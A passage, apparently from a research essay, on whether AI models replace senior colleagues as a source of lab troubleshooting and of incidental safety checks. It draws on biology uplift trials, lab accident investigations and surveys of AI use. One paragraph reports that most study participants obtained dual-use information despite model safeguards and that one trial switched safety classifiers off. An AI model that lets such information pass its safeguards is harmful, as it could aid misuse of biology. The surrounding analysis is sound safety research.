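Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in 2025. The newer models also handle poorly written questions much better, which could especially help beginners, who often don't know the right words. The trial's models were becoming outdated even while it ran. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial, according to METR (2026), which tests AI models and helped run the trial.

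A repeat with current models would therefore probably find a larger benefit. The size of the increase is hard to predict, because better answers don't help someone who already has the right plan but spoils the experiment through manual errors, as some of the 17 presumably did. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues gave a median prediction of only 7% for the model group in a 2026 repeat.

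### Two views of tacit knowledge

The reanalysis bears on an older disagreement about how much of laboratory work people can learn without being shown. On one view, beginners are held back mainly by a lack of tacit knowledge. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, write that the main barrier for an untrained person in biology is often a lack of skill, not knowledge. If so, a model's high scores on written tests are weak evidence of what its user can do at a bench. The delays among the physicists Collins studied fit this view, and so does YouTube's popularity with Active Site's novices.

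Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) take the other side in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, another SecureBio publication. They think the term lumps together skills that differ enormously in difficulty. Their concern is whether inexperience would stop someone from making a weapon, but their estimates of how long people take to learn apply just as well to an ordinary trainee:

- Manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work take "days with supervision; weeks without".
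- Carrying out a protocol in order and on time takes weeks to months.
- Recognising common failures, such as contamination, also takes weeks to months.
- Adjusting a protocol to local equipment and conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing failures that the documentation doesn't cover takes years.

These estimates draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but they aren't measurements. Active Site's results are roughly consistent with the first estimate. Half of the internet group had succeeded at cell culture after about 45 days, and half of the model group after about 31. This is only a loose check, because keeping cells alive for several rounds involves more than manual technique and participants were also working on other tasks. Still, both figures fit the estimate of "weeks without", and having a model didn't reduce the time to days.

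The two sides disagree less than the title of Jia and colleagues' piece suggests. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment takes years to develop and often requires a mentor, and people who stress tacit knowledge don't have to believe that pipetting takes years to learn. They disagree about which missing skills stop a beginner from getting a result.

Active Site's trial gives Jia and colleagues some support on that question. Cell culture, which depends heavily on manual skill and visual judgment, had by far the highest success rate of the three core tasks. The success rate for cloning was much lower, and about half of the model group's participants who attempted it went wrong before their manual skill could matter. However, participants could start some tasks earlier than others, and they had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the success rates don't reflect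 difficulty alone.

If the estimates are about right, trainees need teaching in manual techniques for only a fairly short time. After that, they mostly need help with diagnosis, which takes longest to learn and on which models now outscore experts. A second-year PhD student might therefore get more from a model than Active Site's novices did. Hong and colleagues give a related reason, that people with some expertise can ask precise questions and recognise a wrong answer. So it is risky to assume that trainees will find models as disappointing as the novices did.

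### Bigger gains on a computer

When novices only have to answer questions, models help them far more. Zhang and colleagues, whose study at Scale AI supplied some of the experts' test scores, also compared beginners working on biology problems with and without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which were also used in Active Site's trial, so the age of the models can't explain the different results.

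Zhang and colleagues studied two groups. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered multiple-choice and written questions, alternating between working with models and without them. Another 47, with science backgrounds and programming experience, did longer computing tasks, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Overall, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

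The multiple of 4.16 is large partly because novices without models scored so low. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the study, reports accuracy of 5% without models and 17% with them. Those figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so they may be rounded, or the study's figure may include a statistical adjustment. Either way, novices with models still got most of the answers wrong.

Models often did better alone than when novices used them, both on the VCT and elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people weren't making full use of the models. Something similar may have happened in Active Site's trial, where 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, so the models had no pictures of those participants' cultures to diagnose from.

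Refusals don't seem to have been much of an obstacle. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be used for harm as well as good, despite the models' safeguards. Active Site used models with their safety classifiers switched off. If the participants in Zhang and colleagues' study are typical, trainees won't often have to go back to a colleague because a model refused to help.

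AISI found a similarly large effect on planning. Non-experts who used models to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (range 2.8 to 7.9). But in Active Site's cloning task, more than half of the people with a workable plan still failed.

### The red button at Los Alamos

Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory ran a much smaller trial, with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1, an older model than those in Active Site's trial, and the other five could use only the internet. They had to get harmless bacteria to make a particular protein, which took about three days.

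Three of the five people with the model completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five in the internet group, which did not have the model. After a second attempt, four people in the model group and three in the internet group had completed it. A laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three people in the model group and two in the internet group. A gap of one person is almost no evidence that the model helped, and Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistically significant results. They present it mainly as a way to learn how to run such studies.

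Their observations of how people used the models are more informative. While designing the study, they tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and audio as well as text, and it gave the instructions to press a nonexistent red button. The o1 model used in the comparison seemed to avoid this problem, though participants complained that its answers were too long and slowed them down.

The example shows why local knowledge is useful, even though newer models can probably identify equipment more reliably. A senior colleague who has used the machine knows which buttons it has, and probably also knows that it sticks or that someone moved the filter last week. When the instructions don't match the machine, a trainee working alone has to guess what the model meant, which can lead to improvising.

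In the pilot, an expert also offered help when volunteers in either group got stuck, for example with wording another question for the model. Active Site's trial deliberately left out such help. Because both groups in the pilot had this human supervision, the results can't show what difference it made. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the help may also have made the task look easier for unaided beginners than it was.

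### Whether heavier users do better

AISI reports that in its internal wet-lab studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who interacted with it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. One might expect this pattern if the model's advice is useful, but the report doesn't give the number of participants, the success rates or a comparison with people who had no model, so it is hard to judge how strong the finding is.

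In Active Site's trial, Hong and colleagues found that neither the average amount of text people generated with models per session nor the number of images they uploaded predicted success at cell culture. They could not test this for the harder tasks because too few people succeeded at them.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. In Active Site's trial, a standard-deviation increase in use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the confidence interval (0.71 to 2.73) is compatible with both no relationship and a fairly strong one. The two organisations may also have measured different kinds of use. In AISI's studies, a heavy user could be someone who asks many short questions while working, while in Active Site's trial it could be someone who generates one very long document before starting.

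Neither finding would show that using a model more causes success, because nobody assigned people to use it more or less. Persistent people may ask more questions and also do better for other reasons. People who are struggling may also ask more questions, which would hide a real benefit. In Active Site's trial, scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success at cell culture better than the amount of model use did, so differences between participants mattered.

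### What a comparison with a supervisor would add

Active Site, Zhang and colleagues, and Romero-Severson and colleagues all compared people who had models with people who had only the internet. This design suits studies of misuse, where the worry is a person with no expert to ask. A trainee in a research group can usually ask someone, so the relevant comparison is between a model and the student at the next bench.

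That comparison could change what the cell culture result means. If 95% of novices would have succeeded with a supervisor, the model group's 69% would be far behind, and trainees would have a good technical reason to keep asking people. If only 75% would have succeeded with a supervisor, a model would be nearly as good, and the only strong reasons to ask a person would be ones a trainee might not think of, such as safety. None of these trials shows which figure is closer.

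A better trial for this purpose would have four groups, with access to the internet alone, a model, a supervisor, or both a model and a supervisor. The last group matters because most real trainees will have both. Observers who don't know what the trial is testing could record unsafe steps as well as successes, and safety officers could record each time they had to intervene. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage instead of just counting who finishes. They also suggest studying how AI changes the way novices react to errors, which is very close to studying unsafe workarounds. The participants should include real trainees, and METR and Active Site both want to extend such research to more experienced users.

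Such a trial would be expensive, but not absurdly so. METR puts the cost of Active Site's trial at $1.9 million and says that finding a capable team was a bigger obstacle than money, since the work took four people more than a year. METR also says that adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place. Adding supervisors would be harder, because experienced scientists would have to be available for weeks, and some would be much better teachers than others. So few people finished the core sequence in Active Site's trial that it would be almost useless as a measure if a similar number were split into four groups. Cell culture would be a better measure, since more than half of the novices can do it and nearly everyone who works with human cells has to learn it.

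## What does asking a senior colleague catch besides the technical fault?

Nobody appears to have measured how often a trainee's technical question leads a colleague to stop something dangerous. Official accident reports describe several hazards that people had heard about but did not stop, but these reports are unlikely to include conversations that prevented an accident. Asking probably catches some unsafe workarounds, but there is very little evidence that they usually come to light this way.

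### How the incidental check works

To get a useful answer, the trainee with the cloudy cultures has to explain what they have done so far, including things they may have done badly. They will probably also mention their plan to move to the clean bench, because people asking for advice like to show they have an idea of their own. After a few minutes, the older student knows the trainee's habits and what they plan to do next.

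The older student also knows things that nobody would think to put in a question, such as what the next bench is used for, which cabinet has had problems and the local rules on human cells. If the description doesn't make sense, they can walk over and look, which is how they found the notes on the cabinet's front grille.

To find the cause of a failed experiment, a senior colleague might ask where the trainee keeps the flasks, who else uses the cabinet and what has changed since the last good batch. These questions are technical, but the answers can also reveal a hazard the trainee would not otherwise have mentioned.

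A colleague can then tell the trainee to stop, find them another cabinet, or go to the principal investigator if the trainee seems unconvinced. They may also remember the conversation and look in on the trainee the following week, because someone who was about to grow human cells on a clean bench probably has other gaps in their knowledge. One question can therefore lead the colleague to catch workarounds that the trainee never asks about.

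Some laboratories seem to rely on conversations with senior colleagues for much of their safety teaching. In Digital Science's *The lab safety problem*, the founder of BioRAFT, a laboratory-safety company, recalls that training beyond the general lecture for new staff often meant a postdoc handing over a detailed protocol and encouraging questions. He admits he was more interested in the science than in safety at the time. He has a commercial reason to describe this training as inadequate, but if his experience is common, a trainee's technical questions are one of the few regular chances for anyone else to hear how the trainee works.

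Asking a senior colleague stops an unsafe plan only if the trainee mentions the plan, the colleague recognises the danger and says so, and the trainee listens. If each of these four steps happens 80% of the time, independently of the others, the colleague stops about 41% of unsafe plans, close to the 40 in 100 assumed in the earlier example. The figure rises to 66% if each step happens 90% of the time, and falls to 13% at 60%. These percentages are invented, but they show how a series of fairly reliable steps can still miss most hazards.

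### What surveys show about supervision

The best-known survey of laboratory safety covers supervision and injuries, so it bears only indirectly on the incidental check. The University of California's Center for Laboratory Safety and BioRAFT commissioned it, according to their *Lab Safety 2012 Published Topline*, and Nature's publisher helped launch it. About 2,400 scientists responded. Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks* reports that about 86% of them believed their laboratories were safe places to work, yet just under half had been hurt in one.

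In Laboratory News' *Are you safe in your lab?*, 40% of respondents who had a supervisor said the supervisor did not regularly check how safely they were working. Lab Manager's *Safer Science* gives the same figure for a statement that also covered lab managers and principal investigators, so the problem isn't just that heads of groups are busy.

Working alone was also common. About 35% of respondents said it happened daily in their laboratory, 80% said at least weekly, and 7% said never. Among postdocs and PhD students, about 40% said it happened daily, according to The Scientist's *Lab Safety in the Spotlight*.

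These figures could support either side. If supervisors seldom check on people, a trainee's technical question may be one of the few chances to notice a dangerous habit, and losing it would matter a good deal. But a trainee who often works alone has nobody to ask when improvising, with or without AI. The University of Delaware's *Laboratory Incident* describes an experiment that exploded after a student left out a preparatory step recommended in the published paper on which the procedure was loosely based. The student was working on a Saturday afternoon, when there may have been few people around to ask.

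The survey also shows why incident records can't be used to measure how often asking a senior colleague stops a bad idea. Around 25% of respondents, roughly half of those who had been injured, had injuries they did not report. If so many people don't report an injury, very few will report a bad idea that a colleague talked them out of. The absence of such reports therefore doesn't show whether a laboratory's informal checks work well or even exist.

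The survey is old, and it may have attracted people who care more about safety than most, since 95% said safety was very or quite important to them personally. Neither problem would be easy to correct. A more useful survey for this purpose would ask scientists about the last time they changed a procedure to rescue an experiment, whether anyone else knew beforehand, and what that person said.

### An unreported spill in Taipei

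One of the clearest unsafe workarounds in an official account involves an experienced scientist, not a trainee. *Keeping the Genome in the Bottle* (2004), a training broadcast from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, describes what a 44-year-old virologist in Taipei reportedly did in December 2003 while testing drugs against the SARS virus. He was using a sealed cabinet with attached gloves, and some liquid waste spilled in a connected chamber where the gloves couldn't reach it. He sprayed the area, waited ten minutes, opened the chamber and leaned his head and upper body inside to clean up. About a week later he developed a fever, and tests confirmed SARS.

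He did not report the spill, and CDC's account doesn't mention him consulting anyone first. Almost any colleague would have objected if he had described his plan. To that extent, the case supports the argument that people are safer when they tell someone else what they are about to do.

The case also shows a limit of the incidental check. Trainees ask a colleague for help when a failed result puzzles them, but the virologist had a mess to clean up and an obvious way to do it. He had been doing this work for several months, so he may well have been the person others asked for help. Workarounds like this don't start with a technical question, so a colleague won't hear about them during troubleshooting, whether it is done with a person or a model.

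A SARS infection in Singapore a few months earlier is less useful as evidence about asking. A graduate student whose previous experience was at BSL-2 caught the virus in a BSL-3 laboratory after only a few minutes of training in its procedures. A technician helped him with some of the work, but he was unsupervised for part of it. He was handling a West Nile virus sample that nobody realised also contained SARS virus. *The Review Panel On New SARS Case And Biosafety* (2003), from Singapore's Ministry of Health, attributes the infection to inappropriate procedures and this cross-contamination.

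A senior colleague talking to the student might have noticed how little he knew about working at BSL-3 and told him that others in the laboratory were using SARS virus. But no one could have spotted the contamination from his description of the experiment, because he didn't know about it. The review panel called for competency-based training, which would have protected him more reliably than depending on him to ask the right question.

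### A borrowed method at CDC

In June 2014, a CDC laboratory wanted to test a faster way to identify dangerous bacteria, including the species that causes anthrax. Its supervisor asked for help from an expert in another CDC laboratory, which had already made the technique work with a different group of bacteria and agreed to share its method. The request was sensible, but it still led to a serious incident.

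As CDC (2014) later explained, the samples had to be free of live bacteria before staff could handle them at lower containment. The other laboratory worked with bacteria that do not form spores, the tough dormant form that anthrax bacteria can take, so a method that killed those bacteria could leave anthrax spores alive. The scientist assumed the method would also work on anthrax and moved samples out of BSL-3 containment without adequate proof that they were safe.

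CDC found "incomplete communication" between the laboratories about what one was planning and what the other had done, so the people who understood the method may never have heard the detail that would have worried them. The scientist also misjudged part of the advice and, after a telephone conversation with the other laboratory, waited only half the recommended time before treating the samples as sterile. CDC was not sure that waiting longer would have prevented the incident, but the mistake shows how someone can ask for help and come away with the wrong answer.

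A colleague in the scientist's own laboratory came even closer to the problem by asking whether an additional step, which would have helped to remove spores, might change the machine's readings. They prepared the samples with and without the step to find out. The question concerned exactly the right part of the procedure, but both scientists were thinking about data quality, and neither raised the safety issue.

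They discovered the mistake by luck. The scientist had meant to destroy the test plates after a day but had trouble opening the steriliser door, so the plates went back into the incubator. A week later, the colleague found anthrax bacteria growing on one of them. CDC acknowledged that it would not have discovered the incident if the door had opened. The agency considered it extremely unlikely that anyone had been exposed to live anthrax, and no staff were believed to have become ill.

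This incident shows that asking a colleague does not guarantee that the incidental check will succeed. Several people discussed the work, including one with directly relevant experience. But the person with the right knowledge also had to hear which organism was involved and think about what it might do differently. The borrowed protocol and telephone call did not bring that out, though a face-to-face conversation over a notebook might have.

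### The explosion in Hawaii

The UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016) gives an unusually full account of who knew what before that year's explosion. A tank containing hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded as a postdoctoral researcher pressed a button on its pressure gauge, and she lost an arm. She had joined the group five months earlier to work on bacteria that feed on these gases.

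She had asked about the danger almost as soon as she arrived. In notes for an October 2015 meeting with the principal investigator, she mentioned papers that recommended keeping oxygen below the level at which the mixture could explode. She wanted to know whether the higher oxygen levels the group used on a small scale would be "safe to scale up", and whether she should write risk assessments. The investigators found no answers to these questions, and no further safety concerns in her later meeting notes or notebooks. The principal investigator may have answered in person, since the two met weekly, but the work still moved beyond a small scale.

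The group had been preparing the gases in a one-gallon vessel. The two of them then decided to mix the gases in a 13-gallon tank to make it easier to supply a long experiment. They considered this safe because the pressure stayed well below the tank's limit. In its instructions, the manufacturer restricted the tank to dry air and warned against storing flammable gases in it.

A technician nearly provided the incidental check. When the new tank leaked, the researcher asked him for help, and he found badly cracked seals and replaced them. He knew that hydrogen tanks had special requirements, but he assumed this one would hold air. He later told the investigators that he would not have worked on it if he had known about the hydrogen.

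More direct warnings followed. The researcher told the principal investigator that she was getting electric shocks when she touched the equipment. The day before the explosion, she heard a cracking sound inside the smaller vessel after pressing the button on its gauge, and found the dishes inside cracked and singed. She reported this to him and another postdoc, and he strongly advised her not to use that vessel again. She went on using the large tank, which held the same kind of gas mixture and had the same model of gauge. The investigators later found the small vessel in an incubator, under pressure and with bacteria inside, so the lab may not have kept to even that limited advice.

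The UC Center for Laboratory Safety thinks the cracking sound should have led the group to stop work and investigate, but says the researchers apparently dismissed it as an anomaly. The principal investigator was a recognised expert on these bacteria and had asked the researcher about her safety responsibilities before hiring her. But he had also helped plan the use of the tank, which had worked ten times without exploding. A workaround may be harder to see as dangerous when you helped devise it and it has been producing results.

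This is strong evidence that telling a senior colleague can fail completely, but weaker evidence of how often it fails, because investigators go to laboratories that have had an explosion.

Advice can also be forgotten and leave no record. Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant, died after an accident with a chemical that catches fire in air. *Developing a Culture of Safety in Biomedical Research Training*, a talk published by the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, recounts that someone had told her to ask a postdoc for help with the procedure. When investigators interviewed the postdoc, he couldn't remember what he had told her, so it is impossible to know whether he gave her bad advice, gave good advice that she misunderstood, or never discussed the dangerous part. The case also suggests that colleagues can't always be relied on to remember who needs supervision.

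### A question about frost

Investigated cases of a question stopping a hazard are hard to find. The closest is a second-hand story on a mailing list archived by ILPI, a laboratory-safety website. A researcher cooled a material that was too soft to grind with liquid nitrogen, clamped the lid on the grinding container and started the machine. A supervisor noticed frost on the outside and asked about it. On hearing the answer, the supervisor grabbed the researcher and they both dropped to the floor shortly before the container exploded.

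Nobody seems to have checked the story, and people probably retell it because of its dramatic ending. Even so, it describes the kind of workaround the argument is about. The researcher found a clever way around an ordinary technical problem and didn't see that the solution was dangerous. One question from an experienced person revealed the hazard.

But the researcher hadn't asked for help. The supervisor happened to be nearby, saw something odd and started the conversation. If most workarounds come to light this way, trainees could take all their technical questions to a model and still have much of their current protection, as long as experienced people were in the room. But a question about the plan can prevent a hazard. If the researcher had asked the supervisor about the soft material an hour earlier, there might have been no explosion. Noticing frost on the machine only gave them time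 to take cover.

### Where else a workaround might come to light

A trainee's question is one of several chances to catch unsafe improvisation, and official investigators tend to emphasize formal review more. CDC named the lack of an approved, written study plan as the overriding factor in the anthrax incident. It gave a similar explanation for an incident in another of its branches, and also cited poor project oversight and a lack of continuity in day-to-day leadership. In 2014, one of its laboratories contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with a dangerous one. CDC found that the team had no approved protocol for the work, although the main cause was probably a scientist who didn't follow established practice.

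Formal review has the advantage of not depending on the trainee being puzzled or sociable. Everyone has to write down what they plan to do, so a reviewer who knows about spores can spot a mention of anthrax. It also leaves a record, unlike the advice Sangji received.

Advance review is less effective against improvisation, since a workaround departs from what the reviewer approved. A trainee who moves to a different bench at eight in the evening is unlikely to submit a new plan first. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety says that researchers generally don't repeat formal risk assessments when they change a procedure, even with highly hazardous materials. It recommends that they discuss the risks with the principal investigator before making the change. A stuck trainee might have a similar conversation anyway, but this one is meant for safety, and someone has to remember to have it.

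A formal rule can fail to cover a new situation, as happened at CDC. After the same laboratory sent out live anthrax by mistake in 2006, it began to require the principal investigator's signature before anyone shipped or transferred DNA from dangerous bacteria. The scientists did not apply this rule to the 2014 samples because the samples were for a different kind of test. An experienced colleague who remembered the earlier incident might have recognized the same danger.

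Safety inspections can also catch improvisation, but they are too infrequent and too narrow to catch most of it. The Hawaii laboratory was inspected in January 2016, after the tank had arrived. The inspector used a standard checklist, which covered items such as chemical storage, gas cylinders and training records, and did not question the tank. The UC Center for Laboratory Safety adds that specialised research can be too unfamiliar for university safety staff to recognise its risks. A colleague in the same field is more likely to recognise them, unless they have come to seem normal to that colleague too.

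None of these alternatives looks reliable enough to make informal questions unimportant. The argument about trainees requires only that asking catches some workarounds that nothing else would, even if most workarounds come to light in other ways. The clean bench is a plausible example, because the trainee would see no reason to submit a new plan, no inspector would be there, and a passer-by might see only a person working at a bench.

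### What medicine has learned about calling a senior

Researchers have studied the decision to ask for help much more closely in medicine than in laboratories. A junior doctor who is unsure about a patient has to decide whether to call someone senior, often at a bad time and with some risk of looking foolish. A laboratory trainee's situation is similar enough for this research to be informative, although the differences matter.

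*Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training*, a review of research on trainee doctors, reports that it is important for seniors to be available and approachable. Trainees are more willing to ask when seniors have been clear about when to call. They hold back when seniors are intolerant, talk about how busy they are or complain about earlier calls, and they may be reluctant to call at night. They also worry that if they make an inappropriate request, they will lose trust, independence or reputation, get a poor evaluation or look worse than their peers.

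*Preserving professional credibility* (Kennedy, Regehr and colleagues, BMJ, 2009) found that trainees considered their standing as well as the clinical problem when deciding whether to ask for help. Some worked out a plan before asking, waited for a good moment or chose carefully whom to approach. Making a plan first should help the incidental check, because the trainee is likely to reveal the plan when asking. The other habits could weaken the check, because a trainee who waits for a good moment may carry out the workaround in the meantime, and one who chooses the most easygoing colleague may not choose the one who knows most about safety.

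The senior's credibility also matters. *With a grain of salt?* (Sturman, Jorm and Parker, 2020), a focus group study of Australian doctors training in general practice, identified it as one influence on whether trainees ask their supervisors for help during a consultation. A laboratory trainee may likewise stop going to an older student whose technical advice has been wrong a few times, and would then also lose that person's knowledge of the room and the rules, which might have been sound.

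Not all trainees find it embarrassing to ask for help, however. In *Configurations for obtaining in-consultation assistance from supervisors in general practice training*, a survey of trainee general practitioners, 19% thought asking for help during a consultation lowered patients' opinion of their competence, 25% thought it raised patients' opinion, and 57% thought it had no effect. Trainees who had been at their practice for less than six months had nearly four times the odds of thinking it lowered patients' opinion, although the estimate is imprecise (odds ratio 3.85, range 1.33 to 11.11).

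That last result is worrying if it carries over to laboratories, because newcomers are also the least likely to know what the next bench is used for. It might not carry over, because the survey concerned what patients think, and laboratory trainees don't have patients. They worry about what the colleague they ask will think, since that colleague may later be asked what the trainee is like to work with.

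The biggest difference is why people ask. A junior doctor usually calls because they're worried about the patient, so the call is already partly about safety. The trainee with cloudy cultures is worried about the cultures and doesn't know the clean bench is dangerous. Medical research can help explain why such a trainee might not ask a technical question, but it doesn't show how often answering one would reveal a hazard neither person was looking for.

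This difference may also make laboratory trainees easier to discourage from asking for help. *Supervised workplace learning in postgraduate training* notes that a senior's intolerance may discourage trainees only when it isn't clear that they need help. A doctor whose patient is collapsing will call even a bad-tempered consultant. A third batch of cloudy cultures isn't an emergency, so a sigh from the older student might be enough to make the trainee work it out alone.

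The medical evidence is less helpful on how much harm results when people don't ask. Sturman and colleagues describe asking for help during consultations as important for patient safety, but focus groups can't show how many patients are harmed without it. Even a good estimate would be hard to apply to laboratories, because a senior doctor can examine the patient before treatment and see afterwards whether it worked, while a clear batch from the clean bench would not show that anything was wrong.

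## Do trainees stop asking people when they can ask a model?

Some software engineers and computing students say they now ask a model questions that they used to ask each other. There is much less evidence from laboratories. Most life scientists use AI, but mainly for reading, writing and computing. Nobody appears to have measured whether trainees ask colleagues fewer questions about failed experiments.

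### How bench scientists use AI

The virologists who told SecureBio in 2025 that they did not use language models in their work were probably unusual even then. BioInformatics' *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) in Life Science* (2025), a press release about a survey of 408 scientists and researchers, reports that 87% used AI for research tasks. At Rockefeller University, 75% of the 47 people who answered an informal survey for Natural Selections' *ChatGPT is Changing the Way We Do Science* used language models at work, and the writer was struck by how common this was among older scientists. The difference may partly reflect what people count as work, since a virologist might think of experiments at the bench but not of using ChatGPT to edit an abstract.

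Most of the reported use is desk work. BioInformatics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) is Everywhere in Life Science Labs in 2026* lists data analysis, imaging software, writing, literature review and workflow automation as areas where researchers regularly encounter AI. Anthropic (2025) used an interviewing tool built on its Claude model to conduct 125 short interviews with scientists, who mostly used AI for literature, coding and writing. They also wanted help with hypotheses and experiments, but concerns about trust and reliability were the main barrier in 79% of the interviews. Anthropic recruited them through crowdworking platforms, and they came from more than 50 disciplines, so many of them may never work in a wet lab.

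Microbiologists may not be very different. In September 2026, FEMS, a federation of microbiology societies, asked two of them to try out AI tools for *Microbiology researchers test AI tools (again)*. The tasks were making figures, summarising papers, finding literature, discussing hypotheses and reviewing research, and did not include diagnosing a failed experiment. Two people's tasks are weak evidence of what other microbiologists do, but they suggest what FEMS expected its readers to want.

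Moving desk questions to a model probably does little harm to safety. A trainee who gets a model to fix a plotting script has one less reason to talk to a colleague, but that conversation probably wouldn't have turned to work at the clean bench. The questions that matter here are about the experiment itself, and far fewer surveys cover them.

*LabSafety Bench* cites the most relevant survey, of University of Notre Dame graduate students who often do experiments. More than 10% regularly asked language models about experimental details or used them to help design experiments. More than 30% rated their trust in the models' suggestions at 3 or higher out of 5, which the paper calls moderate to high, although 3 is the midpoint. The survey dates from mid-2025 at the latest, before much of the improvement in models' troubleshooting scores, so the share of students using models this way has probably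 grown.

Industry surveys seem to disagree about AI at the bench. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI's value* that only 1% of those polled at a life sciences conference said AI had value in the wet lab. LIMSforum's *Shadow AI in labs*, a post promoting AI lab notebooks, claims that 77% of scientists use public generative AI tools "at the bench".

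The 1% and 77% figures are both easy to misread. Gaulin, in *Why AI in Life Sciences Is Failing the Wet Lab*, describes the attendees at the conference where the poll was taken as 300 industry leaders, who may not know what a new technician types into a phone. Rock-Torcivia reports that 54% chose regulatory teams and 21% chose research analysis, which also suggests that respondents were choosing where AI helps most. If so, 1% is the share who put the wet lab first, and many others may have seen some value there. In the 77% figure, "the bench" seems to mean anywhere laboratory scientists work. That figure comes from a campaign built around a survey of 150 scientists by Sapio Sciences, which sells electronic lab notebooks. Buntz (2026), in *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*, reports from the same survey that 45% used public AI tools through personal accounts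 to support their work, which could include almost any task.

Interviews give a clearer picture, though from very few people. Of the 12 scientists in *Beyond the Desk*, eight used AI for programming and six for brainstorming about experimental protocols. Three had used it to troubleshoot hardware in the lab or the field, but two were roboticists and the third was a psychologist with a faulty graphics card. The biochemist, the participant most like the trainee with the cloudy cultures, used AI for small planning tasks and to check calculations. She did not think it could plan a whole experiment, because it didn't know how her lab's rooms and stations fit together.

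She also worked in gloves that might have reagents or cells on them, and carried a laminated protocol that she could spray clean. Asking the person at the next bench a question is easier in gloves than typing one, so trainees will probably keep asking people about problems that come up during a procedure. Gloves give them less reason to ask a person when troubleshooting, because that often happens afterwards, when the trainee is looking at a photograph of the failed result with the gloves off.

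The virologists' unanimous "no" therefore describes life scientists in 2026 poorly. A reasonable guess is that a growing minority of trainees regularly ask a model for help with troubleshooting at the bench. None of these surveys shows whether those trainees have stopped asking people.

### Engineers who ask Claude first

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 of them and an analysis of how they used its coding tool. One of the more prominent themes in the interviews was that employees now asked Claude first when they had questions they used to ask colleagues. One employee estimated that they asked Claude 80–90% of their questions. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues came with questions less often, but thought these colleagues got better answers and learned faster.

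The employee who gave the 80–90% estimate also reported asking far more questions than before, so the estimate alone doesn't show how much their contact with colleagues fell. Suppose an engineer used to ask colleagues 20 questions a week. If the engineer now asks 40 and sends 85% of them to Claude, only six go to colleagues. If the engineer now asks 120 and sends the same share to Claude, colleagues get 18, almost as many as before.

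About half of the interviewees said that how they collaborated with their team hadn't changed. Some of the others worked with colleagues much less. One said their dependence on the team had fallen by 80%, but that the remaining 20% was crucial and they still talked to people about it.

Anthropic describes this as a filter in which Claude handles the routine questions and colleagues get the ones that are complex, strategic or dependent on context. That may be sensible for technical problems, but it would be a bad way to catch hazards, because dangerous plans can come up in routine questions. Cloudy cultures are a very routine laboratory problem, yet the trainee's question about them was the one that would have revealed the plan to use the clean bench. If the older student got only the difficult questions, that one might not be among them.

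These engineers are an extreme case. They work for the company that makes the model, their answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded. Software also makes it easier to rely on a model. The engineers preferred to give Claude work they could check easily, and they can often test a suggested fix by running the code. A trainee may have to wait a week to find out whether advice about a cell culture worked. Trainees may therefore be slower than engineers to switch to asking a model, even if the models are equally good in both fields.

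### Computing students and ChatGPT

*All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (Hou, Man and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 17 undergraduate computing students at seven North American universities, held between June and October 2024. Thirteen said help from other students now often came through AI, whether or not they used AI themselves. Senior students noticed less contact between beginners and experienced students, whose relationship is the closest parallel to that between a trainee and an older PhD student.

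In some cases, the helpers turned to ChatGPT. When one student who didn't use AI asked friends for hints, they gave her code from ChatGPT. Another student admitted putting other people's questions into ChatGPT and passing back the answers. A third said that if you admit to struggling, someone will probably tell you to ask ChatGPT.

This could weaken the incidental check even for trainees who never use a model. An older student who says "just ask ChatGPT" before hearing the details learns nothing about the clean bench. One who listens to the whole story and then types it into a model has heard the plan, but may be thinking more about how to phrase the question than about what the trainee is going to do. Counting how often trainees approach colleagues wouldn't detect this, because they still ask.

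Students also missed information they hadn't asked for. One valued talking to people because you can pick up knowledge you weren't looking for, which is what the trainee at the clean bench needed. Another used to browse class message boards to see what others had asked, but stopped after starting to use ChatGPT more. A laboratory trainee may similarly learn that clean benches aren't for cells by overhearing someone else's question, but not if that person asks a model instead.

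The study provides weaker evidence of how much behaviour has changed. Hou and colleagues call the reported changes anecdotal and say nobody has yet confirmed them with other data. People may also see more change in others than in themselves. One student complained that AI had made his peers lazier and less likely to ask each other questions, but when asked about his own habits, he said it had affected him "only a little bit" and that he still compared solutions with friends. If most students would say the same about themselves, the decline is smaller than their descriptions of their peers suggest.

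### Trainee doctors without a senior at hand

Junior doctors are a better comparison in one respect, because they have a supervisor they are supposed to consult. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), Dreher, Sauer and colleagues interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany between March and June 2026. All but one used AI at least weekly, mostly with free tools and on their own devices.

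Nine trainees used AI to check a judgment they had already made. Dreher and colleagues describe this as seeking reassurance from AI instead of from the doctor who trains them, which sounds like the switch that the accident argument predicts. But the trainee they quote as an example was more inclined to ask AI when working alone without a senior physician at hand, whereas "in the hospital you just call the senior physician."

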